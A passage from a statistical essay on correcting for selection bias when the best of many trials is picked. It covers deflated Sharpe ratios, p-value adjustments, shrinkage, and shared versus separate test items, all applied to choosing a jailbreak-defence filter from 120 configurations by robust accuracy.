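The inputs are often missing. Bailey and colleagues write that N is "almost never reported" in published backtests, and a researcher who kept no record of the failures cannot compute V either. As with the filters, a rough guess at N is often good enough. The hurdle is more sensitive to V, since it is proportional to V's square root. V is also ambiguous, because if some of the strategies really are better than others, their differences increase V and the formula treats that real variation as noise. A researcher can instead set V to the value for pure noise, as in the random-walk calculation, but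 this overstates the hurdle when the trials are alike.

Investors can't use the deflated Sharpe ratio to estimate the return they should expect. A value of 76% doesn't mean the observed result should be reduced by 24%. Subtracting the hurdle from the observed Sharpe ratio, which leaves 0.37, doesn't reliably give the true Sharpe ratio either. The hurdle is the Sharpe ratio the winner would be expected to reach by luck if all the strategies were worthless. A strategy much better than the others will usually win without much luck, so subtracting the full hurdle will understate its true Sharpe ratio.

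A 95% cutoff is also stricter than a test with a 5% error rate. Among 100 independent worthless strategies with normal errors, the best reaches a deflated value of 95% only if it beats the hurdle, the expected maximum, by 1.645 standard errors. That is about 4.2 standard errors above zero, which happens in only 0.15% of searches. An exact test with a 5% error rate would require 3.3 standard errors. The formula is stricter because it adds the uncertainty of a single, unselected score to the expected maximum, although the maximum of 100 draws varies less than half as much as a single draw. Someone who reads "95%" as a 5% risk of being fooled by the search will reject many good strategies.

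Zheng's experiment shows that strict checks can also reject many real signals. He planted five real signals among 40 simulated strategies and adopted the best one only if it passed four checks, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95%. When the real signals averaged 1.4 standard errors above zero, picking the highest score without the checks chose a worthless strategy 24% of the time. The checks eliminated these errors, but he adopted a strategy in under 5% of runs. At 2.9 standard errors, picking the highest score was wrong only 1% of the time, and with the checks he still adopted nothing in 40% of runs. The checks are therefore useful mainly where signals are weak and a false discovery is much worse than a missed one.

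He also found that the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every real signal, even those four standard errors above zero, when he computed it on total returns. Market-wide swings obscured the differences between strategies. The check worked once he used the market's return as the baseline and subtracted it from each strategy's return.

An investor who picks the strategy with the best backtest can expect to lose money if strategies' accumulated profits tend to drift back to a long-run level, because the strategy that rose furthest above that level has the furthest to fall. Bailey and colleagues simulated such a process, in which half of any deviation disappears after about 138 observations, and found that the better a strategy had done in the first half of the data, the worse it did in the second. The formula for the hurdle leaves this effect out. It assumes that luck in the backtest has no effect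 on later returns, so a winning strategy with no real merit should earn nothing in future.

### Harvey and Liu's haircut

Practitioners have long dealt with inflated backtests by cutting the reported Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, call this a serious mistake because it reduces strong results too much and marginal ones too little. They start instead from the p-value, the probability that a worthless strategy would score at least this far from zero. They raise the p-value to allow for the number of tests, then find the Sharpe ratio that would have produced the raised p-value in a single test. They call the reduction from the reported Sharpe ratio to this one the haircut.

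In their example, a strategy has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns, with a p-value of 0.0008. If it was the best of 200 independent tests, the p-value becomes 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or 0.15. In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so the haircut (the percentage reduction in the Sharpe ratio) is nearly 60%. The same calculation reduces a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 to about 1.28, a haircut of about 14%.

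The haircut gives investors a Sharpe ratio, which is easier to use than a probability. The 0.32 is the Sharpe ratio that would be equally convincing from a single test, not an estimate of what the strategy will earn. The two methods also differ less than their outputs suggest. With 200 trials and the variance expected from pure noise, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 73% for the strategy at 0.75 and over 99.9% for the one at 1.5, so under both methods the first result is doubtful and the second is convincing.

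When tests are correlated, the simple formula above no longer holds, and Harvey and Liu offer three ways to adjust the p-values. Bonferroni's method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's is a less severe version that works through the p-values in order. Both limit the chance of making any false discovery. The third, by Benjamini, Hochberg and Yekutieli, limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted strategies. On six strategies with p-values from 0.005 to 0.06, Bonferroni's method accepts one at the 5% level, Holm's accepts two and the third accepts four. Harvey and Liu leave skewed and fat-tailed returns to future research, which is a point in favour of the deflated Sharpe ratio.

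### White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

White's Reality Check, published in 2000, is an older approach that needs no formula for the maximum. It builds artificial histories by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, using the same days for every strategy. It shifts each strategy's results so that, on average, the strategy only equals the benchmark, then records the best score among all the strategies in each artificial history. The p-value is the share of these best scores that exceed the one the researcher found.

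Since every strategy keeps its own returns on the chosen days, near-copies stay near-copies, and the method accounts for the correlation between trials without requiring an estimate of the effective number of trials. Drawing whole blocks also preserves some of the dependence between one day and the next. The returns needn't be normal, but the researcher must choose a block length and do more computing.

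The Reality Check is weaker when a search includes very bad strategies. It treats each of them as if it were as good as the benchmark, so a bad strategy with erratic results can score highly in the artificial histories and hide one that really beats the benchmark. Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability divides each strategy's result by its own standard error and largely removes the influence of strategies that did far worse than the benchmark, so adding hopeless strategies to the search is much less likely to hide a good result.

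Both tests need the complete return series of every strategy tried, including abandoned ones. An outside investor rarely has these. The investor can still compute a deflated Sharpe ratio for several plausible values of N and V using only the winner's returns and a rough idea of how many strategies were tried.

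## A jailbreak defence chosen from 120 configurations: the correction applied to robust accuracy

The company's safety team can make the same correction for its filters because it has the three inputs required: the winner's score, the number of trials and a measure of how much the scores vary. No published work appears to have applied the deflated Sharpe ratio to robust accuracy or any other kind of accuracy, so the version below is derived from known parts. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, used the ratio to judge trading strategies that language models had designed. He argues that any system that searches and then reports its own best result needs a correction of this kind, but he didn't test one outside finance. *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance* starts from the same idea, treating the state-of-the-art score on a benchmark as the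 maximum of a sample, but aims to estimate how well the best classifier really performs.

In this version of the example, each of the 120 configurations is tested on its own 500 attack prompts, so the errors in their scores are independent. The team knows from long use that the current filter, the baseline, has a robust accuracy of 80%. The 120 scores average 80%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points, and the best configuration stops 427 of its 500 attacks, or 85.4%.

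### From daily returns to attack prompts

Each part of the investment problem has a counterpart here:

| Trading strategies | Jailbreak filters |
|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Robust accuracy |
| Worthless strategy: true Sharpe ratio of 0 | Filter no better than the baseline: true robust accuracy of 80% |
| T returns | n = 500 prompts |
| N strategies tried | N = 120 configurations |
| Spread of Sharpe ratios across trials | Spread of scores across configurations |

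Write p₀ for the baseline's robust accuracy and p̂ for the winner's score. If all the filters are as good as the baseline, each score has a standard error of σ = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), and

hurdle = p₀ + m(N) × σ

deflated value = Φ( (p̂ − hurdle) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n ) )

where m(N) is the average largest of N standard normal draws, as before. The denominator is the standard error at the winner's own score, because the Sharpe formula also uses the observed value there. With a single trial m(N) is zero, the hurdle equals the baseline, and the formula becomes an ordinary comparison of one score with 80%.

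The correction no longer includes the skewness and kurtosis terms, which allow for errors in the standard deviation that a Sharpe ratio divides by. Robust accuracy is an average without that division, so its standard error depends on the variance of a single result. For a pass/fail result that variance is p(1 − p), so once the team knows p, the third and fourth moments add no information.

The original formula gives the same result. Suppose someone computes a "Sharpe ratio" for pass/fail results with p = 80%. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the ratio is 2. The skewness is −1.5 and the kurtosis is 3.25, so the expression under the square root is 1 + 3 + 2.25 = 6.25. For any p, this expression simplifies to 1/(4(1 − p)²), which depends only on p.

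The correction is easier to use here than in finance, because a filter's score and the number of prompts are enough. *VST* (2026), which searched for stock-trading signals, computed a hurdle for 852 portfolios but not the full deflated Sharpe ratio, because its records didn't include the returns needed to calculate skewness and kurtosis.

The formula assumes that the filter never saw the test prompts during training. Gençay gave one trading strategy access to the next day's returns, and its Sharpe ratio of 34.7 had a deflated value of 1.00. A filter trained on its own test prompts would pass the correction just as easily.

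### The winner at 85.4%

For 120 trials, the two-quantile formula gives m(N) = 2.59, so the hurdle is 80 + 2.59 × 1.79 = 84.6%. If all 120 filters were exactly as good as the old one, the best of them would score 84.6% on average.

The winner beats the hurdle by 0.76 points. Its standard error is √(0.854 × 0.146/500), or 1.58 points, so the margin is 0.48 standard errors and the deflated value is 68%. Using the exact m(N) of 2.57 gives 69%. Without the correction, the same calculation uses the winner's 5.4-point lead over the baseline, which is 3.42 standard errors, and gives 99.97%.

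The same 85.4% would have a deflated value of 95% as the best of ten and 39% as the best of 1,000.

These figures treat the baseline's 80% as exact. If the team had measured it on only 500 prompts, its standard error would be 1.79 points. The combined standard error would then be √(1.58² + 1.79²) = 2.39 points, and the deflated value would fall to 62%.

### Bonferroni and Šidák on the same score

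The p-value adjustments that Harvey and Liu use for trading strategies work for filters too. They start from the chance that one filter, no better than the baseline, would score 85.4% or more. That score is 5.4/1.79 = 3.02 standard errors above 80%, which has a probability of 0.127%. (The standard error here is the baseline's, because the calculation supposes that the filter is no better.)

Bonferroni's method gives 120 × 0.127% = 15.2%. Šidák's method, which is the formula from their example of 200 independent tests, gives the chance that at least one of the 120 filters gets there:

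1 − (1 − 0.00127)¹²⁰ = 14.1%

Bonferroni's figure is slightly higher because the correction counts a search twice if two filters reach 85.4%, but it is a valid upper limit no matter how the errors depend on one another. Using the binomial distribution for the number of passes, instead of the normal curve, lowers the two figures to 13.1% and 12.3%.

Even if none of the filters were an improvement, about one search in seven or eight would produce a winner this good, so the score is weak evidence for the new filter. A reader who sees a deflated value of 68% will probably subtract it from 100% and conclude that the risk of a fluke is 32%, more than twice the true figure.

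The gap arises for the same reason that the 95% cutoff for trading strategies is strict. The deflated value comes from dividing the winner's 0.8-point lead over the hurdle by the 1.58-point error of a single score, but the best of 120 scores has a standard deviation of only about 0.76 points. Dividing by 0.76 instead gives 1.05, which a standard normal draw exceeds about 15% of the time, in line with the Bonferroni and Šidák results.

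A filter must stop 436 of the 500 attacks (87.2%) to reach a deflated value of 95%. If all 120 filters were equal to the baseline, the best one would stop that many in about 0.2% of searches. A binomial test with an actual error rate of 5% would require 430 stopped attacks (86.0%). That score has a deflated value of only 81%.

The stricter threshold is more likely to miss a real improvement. A new filter with a true robust accuracy of 86%, a large improvement, has a 53% chance of reaching 430 but only a 24% chance of reaching 436. Šidák's method is the better choice for a team that wants a yes-or-no answer and knows how many configurations it tried. The hurdle is the most useful part of the deflated Sharpe ratio here, because a reader can compare 85.4% directly with 84.6%.

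*Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.978 after about 50 configurations and wrongly interprets it as a 97.8% probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero. The value also looks wrong, because the Sharpe ratio of 1.63, hurdle of 0.93 and 756 daily returns in the same passage give about 0.88.

### Some filter or this filter

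Bonferroni and Šidák test the claim that none of the 120 filters beats the baseline, but the company wants to know whether the one filter it will install does. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (Pav, 2019) points out that these methods control the error rate for searches in which every candidate is bad. If some candidates are good and a bad one still wins, it must have had a very high score to beat them, so it will probably pass the test too. In Pav's simulations, some tests approved nearly all such winners, although they were rare.

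Pav's alternative takes the runner-up into account. When scores are independent and equally precise, its p-value is the chance that a filter no better than the baseline reaches the winner's score, divided by the chance that it reaches the runner-up's. Suppose the runner-up scored 84.0%, about what luck alone would produce. A filter no better than the baseline has a 0.127% chance of reaching the winner's 85.4% and a 1.27% chance of reaching 84.0%, so the p-value is 10%. If the runner-up had scored 85.2%, the p-value would be 70%, because a filter that reaches 85.2% often reaches 85.4% too.

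The second result arises because the test covers only the winner and conditions on its having beaten the runner-up, which leaves little information when the two are close, even though two filters at 85% seem more promising than one. Pav found that the test has low power when the candidates are similar and high power when one is far better than the rest. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose another method for inferring the winner's true performance, which works under any dependence between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias.

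A simpler option is a lower limit for the winner's true robust accuracy. *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* (2026) calculates such a limit for every configuration, each with an error probability of 5% divided by the number of configurations. All the limits then hold together at least 95% of the time, so the winner's holds too, whichever filter wins. For a pass/fail score, the limit is the smallest q below p̂ for which

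n × [ p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)) ] ≤ ln(N/0.05)

With p̂ = 85.4% and n = 500, the lower limit is 81.3% if the team tried one configuration and 78.5% if it tried 120. Because 78.5% is below the baseline, the team cannot claim an improvement at this confidence level after trying 120 configurations. The inequality used to calculate the limit is conservative, so the true error rate is lower than 5%.

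### When some filters really are better

Every calculation so far has compared the winner with the winner of a search among equally robust configurations. Real configurations differ in robustness, and the better ones are more likely to win, so luck accounts for less of the winner's score.

Suppose the true robust accuracies of the configurations follow a normal distribution with standard deviation w around their average. The scores add measurement noise with standard deviation σ, so they have a total spread of √(σ² + w²). The winner's average lead over the field is m(N) times that spread. Part of the lead is real and part is luck, and for normal distributions the two parts are on average in proportion to the two variances. The share due to luck is σ²/(σ² + w²), so

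selection inflation = m(N) × σ² / √(σ² + w²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive an equivalent formula for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. For 120 filters with σ = 1.79 points, it gives:

| True spread w (points) | Winner's average lead (points) | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.6 |
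| 0.89 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 1.79 | 6.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 3.58 | 10.3 | 8.2 | 2.1 |

As the true differences between configurations grow, the winner's lead grows and the inflation in its measured robust accuracy falls. The inflation falls even if the normal distribution doesn't hold. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves for a related selection problem that true differences between candidates can only reduce the selection bias, compared with when all candidates are equal.

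Viakhirev and colleagues also ran their test of eight candidates, with eight items each, on a language model. The candidates were combinations of settings, such as the temperature and the number of worked examples in the prompt. On school maths problems, the largest of the eight errors averaged 17.6 points. The winner's score would have been inflated by that much if the combinations had been equally good, but it exceeded the winner's true accuracy by only 7.3 points. On a harder test of general knowledge and reasoning, where luck played a larger part in choosing the winner, the two figures were much closer, at 24.1 and 21.4 points.

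A hurdle built from the observed spread is also too high when the configurations truly differ, because the spread includes those differences as if they were noise. With w = σ, the total spread is 2.53 points and the hurdle becomes 80 + 2.59 × 2.53 = 86.6%. The average winner in such a search scores 86.5%, so the correction would remove its entire lead, although half of that lead is real.

Worse, a few broken configurations can make the hurdle meaningless. Suppose training failed for five of the 120 filters, so they stop only 40% of attacks, while the other 115 match the baseline. The spread then rises to about 8.2 points and the hurdle to 101%.

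A team could also lower the hurdle by adding configurations that score close to the average. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a later paper by Gençay, examines searches that compute the hurdle from their own results as they run. Each additional trial near the average raises m(N) a little but reduces the observed spread by more. If the team added 60 filters that all scored exactly 80%, the spread would fall from 1.79 to 1.46 points and the hurdle from 84.6% to 84.0%, so the winner would look better even though the extra trials had found nothing. Gençay's two proposed remedies are a minimum spread fixed in advance and a rule that the hurdle may never go down.

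Calculating the hurdle from noise alone avoids all three problems. That noise is 1.79 points, given the baseline and the number of prompts. Comparing the observed spread with this figure still shows how much the filters truly differ.

### The score to expect from the winner

A company deciding between an extra filter and more human moderators needs to know how well the winning defence will perform in use, not just whether it beats the baseline. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, shows that "winner's curse" has several meanings in the literature. Some authors compare the winner's estimate with the best true value among all the candidates, some measure against a control, and others compare the estimate with the winner's own true value. Selection inflation is the last of these.

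The hurdle doesn't answer the second question, but shrinkage does. It moves each score towards the average of all the scores, by the share of the variance that is due to noise:

expected true score = average + (1 − σ²/spread²) × (score − average)

In the running example, the observed spread is 1.79 points, exactly what noise alone would produce. The factor in brackets is therefore zero, so the correction removes the winner's whole lead and leaves an expected true score of 80%.

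A second search also tries 120 filters that average 80%, but their scores have a spread of 2.53 points and the best filter scores 86.4%. Noise explains only half of the variance in this search, so half of the 6.4-point lead remains, and the best filter's expected true score is 83.2%.

| | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the 120 scores (points) | 1.79 | 2.53 |
| Best score | 85.4% | 86.4% |
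| Chance of such a maximum among equals (Šidák) | 14% | 2% |
| Deflated value, hurdle from noise alone | 68% | 87% |
| Deflated value, hurdle from the observed spread | 68% | 46% |
| Expected true score (shrinkage) | 80.0% | 83.2% |

In the second search, the winner's true robust accuracy is estimated at 83.2%, with a standard deviation of about 1.26 points, so the chance that it is above 80% is about 99%. The standard deflated value for the same filter is 46%. The two numbers differ so much because they rest on different assumptions. The deflated value compares the winner with the best of 120 worthless filters, on the assumption that the observed spread is due to luck. Shrinkage treats the extra spread as evidence that about half of the filters are better than the baseline, so it would be surprising if the winner were not one of them.

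The shrinkage formula does not use the number of trials. A longer search produces a higher winning score, and the formula then subtracts more points because it removes a fixed share of a bigger lead. A team needs the scores of the losing configurations to calculate the average and the spread. A team that kept only the winner's score and a rough count of trials can calculate a hurdle but cannot apply the shrinkage formula.

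Shrinkage has a weakness too, because even 120 scores don't determine the spread precisely. In the first search, a 95% confidence interval for the total spread extends up to 2.05 points, which allows a true spread of one point. The winner's expected score would then be 81.3% instead of 80%. An estimate of exactly zero improvement is therefore too pessimistic, but the data give little reason to expect more than a point or so.

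The five broken filters distort this correction as much as they distort the hurdle. They increase the spread to 8.2 points, so the formula attributes 95% of the variance to real differences. It therefore shrinks a winner at 85.4% only to 85.1%, even though the filters that had any chance of winning were all equal. The team should leave out failed training runs before estimating the spread, or use a method that doesn't assume a bell curve. Hu and Tang saw a mild form of this problem in their data, where occasional disastrous rewrites made the normal model overstate how much of a winner's lead was real.

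Shrinkage nonetheless did well on average in their tests. Small language models repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a task, and Hu and Tang compared the score of each round's winner with its accuracy on several hundred other questions. When the winners came from tests of 16 questions, their average lead was 5.0 points too high. Shrinkage, with a factor estimated from the scores themselves, reduced that error to at most 0.6 points. The factor estimated from a single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

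*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a correction that doesn't rely on the normal distribution. The method draws a smaller set of tasks at random from the full test, ranks all the systems on it, and records how far the winner's score on that set exceeds the same system's score on the full test. It repeats this thousands of times, averages the excess, and scales the average down because the full test has more tasks. The method needs every system's result on every task and assumes that all the systems were given the same test, so the team couldn't use it on filters tested with separate prompts.

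On a public coding benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 systems, the two leaders tied at 79.2%, a score that Xu and colleagues estimate is inflated by 0.9 points. The inflation would have been about 4.9 points if the 173 systems had been equally good and each had taken its own test. It was smaller because the systems differed widely in quality and all faced the same 500 tasks.

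## Configurations scored on the same test prompts

A team usually tests all its filters on the same prompts, and luck then adds much less to the best score than it would with separate prompts for each filter. Zhang and Zhao measured this difference using Orcetra, their program that tries one prediction model after another on a table of data until time runs out, then keeps the best. They had compared Orcetra with two established tools, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with 60 seconds for each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%.

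They then found that Orcetra had two unfair advantages. It scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the highest score, whereas the other systems chose their models using training data and used the test data only once. It also checked the elapsed time only between candidates, so it ran for a median of 120 seconds per dataset, about twice as long as AutoGluon.

Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra now chose its model on separate validation data, an outside process enforced the deadline, and each tool got an equal share of the machine. Orcetra's win rate on those datasets fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining lead over each rival was small enough to be due to chance.

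### How much of the fall came from selection

Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets in two ways to isolate the effect of selection. Orcetra won 37.5% of the datasets when scored by its best test result, and 32.7% when scored by the test result of the model that did best on the validation data. Selecting on the test data therefore added 4.8 percentage points to the win rate, or five datasets. They attribute most of the remaining fall to unequal computing time.

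They also measured the inflation in accuracy on 58 classification datasets. For each dataset, they took the first N candidates that Orcetra had tried and compared the best test score among them with the test score of the candidate that the validation data would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 points after two candidates, 0.13 after ten and 0.27 after 80, although few searches got as far as 80. The formula σ√(2 ln N), with 40 candidates and each dataset's own standard error, had predicted 1.30 points, about five times as much.

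Their explanation is that Orcetra tested every candidate on the same rows of data, so the candidates shared most of their luck. That is probably the main reason, but it can't account for the whole factor of five. The square-root formula is too high to begin with, and the searches in the rerun tried a median of 16 candidates, not 40. With the exact m(16) of 1.77, the same standard errors would give about 0.85 points. Some candidates were also truly better than others, and Zhang and Zhao acknowledge that they compared the winner with a candidate that was itself well chosen. (The August 2026 version of their paper still has placeholders for the plots of the corrected run, so the figures may change.)

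The gap averaged 0.27 points but was very uneven. It was exactly zero on two thirds of the classification datasets and 3.25 points on one. Orcetra's original median lead over its better rival was only 0.10 points, so a small average inflation was enough to change several winners.

### Why shared luck cancels

If the 500 attack prompts happen to be slightly easier to stop than the ones users will send, every filter tested on them scores a little too high, but none gets an advantage over the others. Only luck that differs between filters can change which one scores best.

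To put this in symbols, write the score of filter i as

score = p + C + Eᵢ

where p is the true robust accuracy that all the filters have in common, C is the error shared by all of them and Eᵢ is the filter's own error. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two filters. C then has variance rσ², and each Eᵢ has variance (1 − r)σ². Because C appears in every score, the best score is p + C plus the largest of the Eᵢ. C is zero on average, and the Eᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ√(1 − r), so for normal errors

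expected best score = p + m(N) × σ√(1 − r)

With r = 0, this is the earlier formula for separate prompts. With r = 1, all the filters get the same score and the inflation is zero. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation.

### Counting disagreements

The team can find σ√(1 − r) from the disagreement rate, without estimating a correlation. The disagreement rate, d, is the share of prompts on which exactly one of two filters stops the attack. If the filters are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the difference between their results on one prompt is +1 with probability d/2, −1 with probability d/2, and 0 otherwise. This difference has variance d, so the difference between their scores over n prompts has variance d/n.

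The same difference is also Eᵢ − Eⱼ, since C cancels, and its variance is 2(1 − r)σ². Setting the two expressions equal gives

σ√(1 − r) = √( d / (2n) )

This is the usable noise, the part of the error that can decide the winner. Prompts that both filters stop, or that both let through, contribute nothing to it. Two filters at 80% with independent errors would disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of prompts, and the formula then gives the full 1.79 points. For 120 equal filters at 80%, all tested on the same 500 prompts:

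| Disagreement rate d | Correlation r | Usable noise (points) | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.94 | 0.45 | 81.1% |
| 4% | 0.88 | 0.63 | 81.6% |
| 8% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 82.3% |
| 16% | 0.50 | 1.26 | 83.3% |
| 32% | 0 | 1.79 | 84.6% |

To measure d, the team needs the result of every filter on every prompt. The team doesn't need to adjust separately for randomness in the chatbot's answers, because that randomness also causes disagreements, even between two runs of the same filter.

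Disagreement rates vary from pair to pair. Two seeds of one filter might disagree on 3% of prompts, while two filters built on different ideas might disagree on 12%. The average over all pairs is a reasonable approximation. A cautious team can use the highest rate instead, since this gives an upper limit for normal errors, by the Sudakov–Fernique inequality. With 12%, the hurdle would be 82.8%.

### The winner at 85.4%, on shared prompts

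Suppose the team tests all 120 filters and the baseline on the same 500 prompts, with a typical disagreement rate of 8%. The hurdle is then 82.3%, down from the 84.6% calculated for separate prompts.

As before, the winner stops 427 attacks and the baseline stops 400. Their results differ on 41 prompts, about 8%. Of these attacks, 34 are stopped only by the winner and seven only by the baseline. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n), or 1.26 points. The winner leads by 5.4 points, which is 3.1 points more than the 2.3 expected from luck. That excess is about 2.4 standard errors, so the deflated value is 99%. It was 62% when every filter and the baseline had separate prompts.

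An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the winner were no better than the baseline, each of the 41 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance that 34 or more would favour the winner would be about 1 in 79,000. Bonferroni's method raises that chance to 0.15%, compared with about 15% for the same score on separate prompts.

The team gets the full benefit only if it scores the baseline on the same prompts. If it instead uses the baseline's 80% known from long use, the shared error no longer cancels, and an easy set of prompts could lift all 120 filters above the baseline at once. The standard error is then the winner's full 1.58 points, and the deflated value is 97%.

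Scoring the configurations on the same prompts also doesn't make the 85.4% itself more precise. The result is strong evidence that the new filter beats the old one, but the share of attacks the new filter will stop in use is still uncertain by about three points either way, even before allowing for the inflation from picking the best result.

When the filters truly differ, usable noise replaces σ in the earlier formula for selection inflation. With a true spread of 1.79 points, the winner's score is inflated by 3.25 points on separate prompts and by about 1.0 point on shared prompts with d = 8%.

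### Shared and separate items in 448 settings

Viakhirev and colleagues tested both designs on stored results. Their 448 settings combine nine groups of candidates with different group sizes, numbers of test items and ways of assigning them. In one comparison, eight configurations of a language model had 64 general-knowledge questions between them. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the best score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each answered eight questions of its own, the excess was 18.87 points. (Measured against the winner's own true accuracy instead, the figures are 3.5 and 21.4 points.)

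Testing every configuration on the same questions reduced inflation in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to judge, typically by a factor of about five. Part of that reduction comes from asking each configuration more questions. Eight configurations answering the same 64 questions produce 512 answers, while splitting the questions among them gives eight each and only 64 answers in total. Having eight times as many questions per configuration would reduce the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, even if the configurations' errors were uncorrelated. In the general-knowledge example, the largest of the eight errors fell from 24.1 to 5.2 points on average, a factor of 4.7. The remaining factor of only about 1.7 comes from shared errors that cancel when configurations are compared, and it corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6.

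If a safety team has few good attack prompts and running them takes little compute, the factor of five is the relevant one. If each prompt needs an automated attack that takes a lot of compute, the relevant comparison is between designs with the same number of runs. Sharing prompts still helps in that case, but less.

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved upper limits on the expected largest error that hold for any error distribution. The limits are sharp, so they can't be lowered without further assumptions. They depend on the total variance V, the sum of the variances of the N scores. The last two columns give the limits when every score has the same standard error σ.

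| Relation between the errors | Upper limit | N = 8 | N = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | √((N − 1)/N) × √V | 2.65σ | 10.9σ |
| No negative correlations | ((N − 1)/N) × √V | 2.47σ | 10.9σ |
| Independent | √((N − 1)/(2N)) × √V | 1.87σ | 7.7σ |
| Independent and normal (actual value) | m(N) × σ | 1.42σ | 2.57σ |

The first limit dates from 1985, and the next two are new. Scores on shared items usually belong in the second row, because filters tend to do badly on the same prompts. Eight of the nine groups belonged there. The ninth, 16 wine classifiers, included a negatively correlated pair. A team should therefore check the correlations before using the lower limit.

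These limits are safe but loose. In the general-knowledge example with shared questions, the limit was 14.9 points and the actual excess was 3.1. For 120 filters with a standard error of 1.79 points, the second row allows for 19 points of luck, and almost no real improvement would exceed that. Viakhirev and colleagues describe the limits as ceilings, not predictions. The limit for shared items is especially loose because V includes the common error, which raises every score without affecting which candidate scores highest.

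The normal model is usually more accurate when configurations share test items. For the three groups with accuracies above 95%, it still overstated the inflation with 64 shared items, predicting 1.1 to 1.4 points when the actual excess was 0.8 to 1.0, but it was off by much less than with separate items. If two filters disagree on only five of 500 prompts, a team should use the exact coin-toss test, because a bell curve is a poor approximation for five coin tosses.

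### The effective number of trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio takes the number of trials, N, as an input, so investment researchers often account for correlation by reducing N instead of the noise. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would give the same expected maximum. For 120 filters with a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum is half of 2.57σ, or 1.28σ. The best of six independent filters averages 1.27σ, so the effective number is about six. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 18.

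One way to estimate the effective number of independent trials is to cluster trials with similar results and count the clusters. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) describes an algorithm that does this for trading strategies and gives both the number of trials and the variance between them. In *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets*, Sebastian and Gebbie (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine clusters, which lowers m(N) from about 3.5 to 1.5. Even with this very lenient count, their strategy failed, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of only 0.40.

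Clustering counts all the configurations in a cluster as one trial. If 30 seeds of the same filter give different results on 3% of prompts, the team still has 30 slightly different chances at a high score, so counting them as one trial sets the hurdle too low.

The other common method uses the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between all pairs of trials. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, defines the effective number as

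N_eff = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

where the λs are the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each independent direction. The formula is equivalent to N² divided by the sum of the squares of all the entries in the matrix. If 120 filters formed four unrelated groups of 30 identical ones, that would be 120²/(4 × 30²) = 4, which is correct.

The formula can be badly wrong for filters that share their prompts. If every pair of the 120 filters has a correlation of 0.75, it gives 120/(1 + 119 × 0.75²), or 1.8, instead of six, and the hurdle would be at most 81.0% instead of 82.3%. An error common to all the trials dominates the eigenvalues, although it doesn't affect which trial scores best. Nikolopoulos derives his result for searches made up of families of similar strategies and doesn't claim that the measure works for every pattern of correlation.

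A team can avoid the problem by removing the common error before computing the correlations. To do this, it subtracts the average result of all the filters on each prompt from each filter's result on that prompt. In the example, the formula then gives 119 effective trials, which the team should combine with the usable noise of 0.89 points.

Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, apply an eigenvalue method to the settings of their trading strategies rather than to the results. This needs less data, but similar settings don't guarantee similar results. Two filters that differ only in their seeds may stop different attacks, and two with very different learning rates may stop the same ones.

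### Correcting twice for the same correlation

A team can account for shared luck by reducing the noise or by reducing the number of trials. If it does both, the hurdle will be too low. For the 120 filters with d = 8%, the possible combinations are:

| Noise used | Number of trials used | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Full, 1.79 points | 120 | 84.6% (too high) |
| Full, 1.79 points | 6 | 82.3% |
| Usable, 0.89 points | 120 | 82.3% |
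| Usable, 0.89 points | 6 | 81.1% (too low) |

The last row is an easy mistake to make, because the usual formula for the hurdle uses the observed spread of the scores. When all the filters are scored on the same prompts, the difficulty of those prompts moves every score up or down together, and this shared movement doesn't appear in the spread. For equal filters with d = 8%, the observed spread will be about 0.89 points, not 1.79. The observed spread already allows for the correlation, so a team that uses it should keep N at 120.

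Hu and Tang report a related error in an earlier approximation of their own. Their systems compare each rewritten instruction with the current version, so all the measured gains contain the same error from the current version's score. That shared error doesn't affect the spread among the rewrites. In the notation used for the filters, the difference between two scores has variance d/n, but noise contributes only half of that to the variance among the scores. Their earlier approximation subtracted the noise of the comparison with the current version, which was too much. They later subtracted the noise between rewrites instead.

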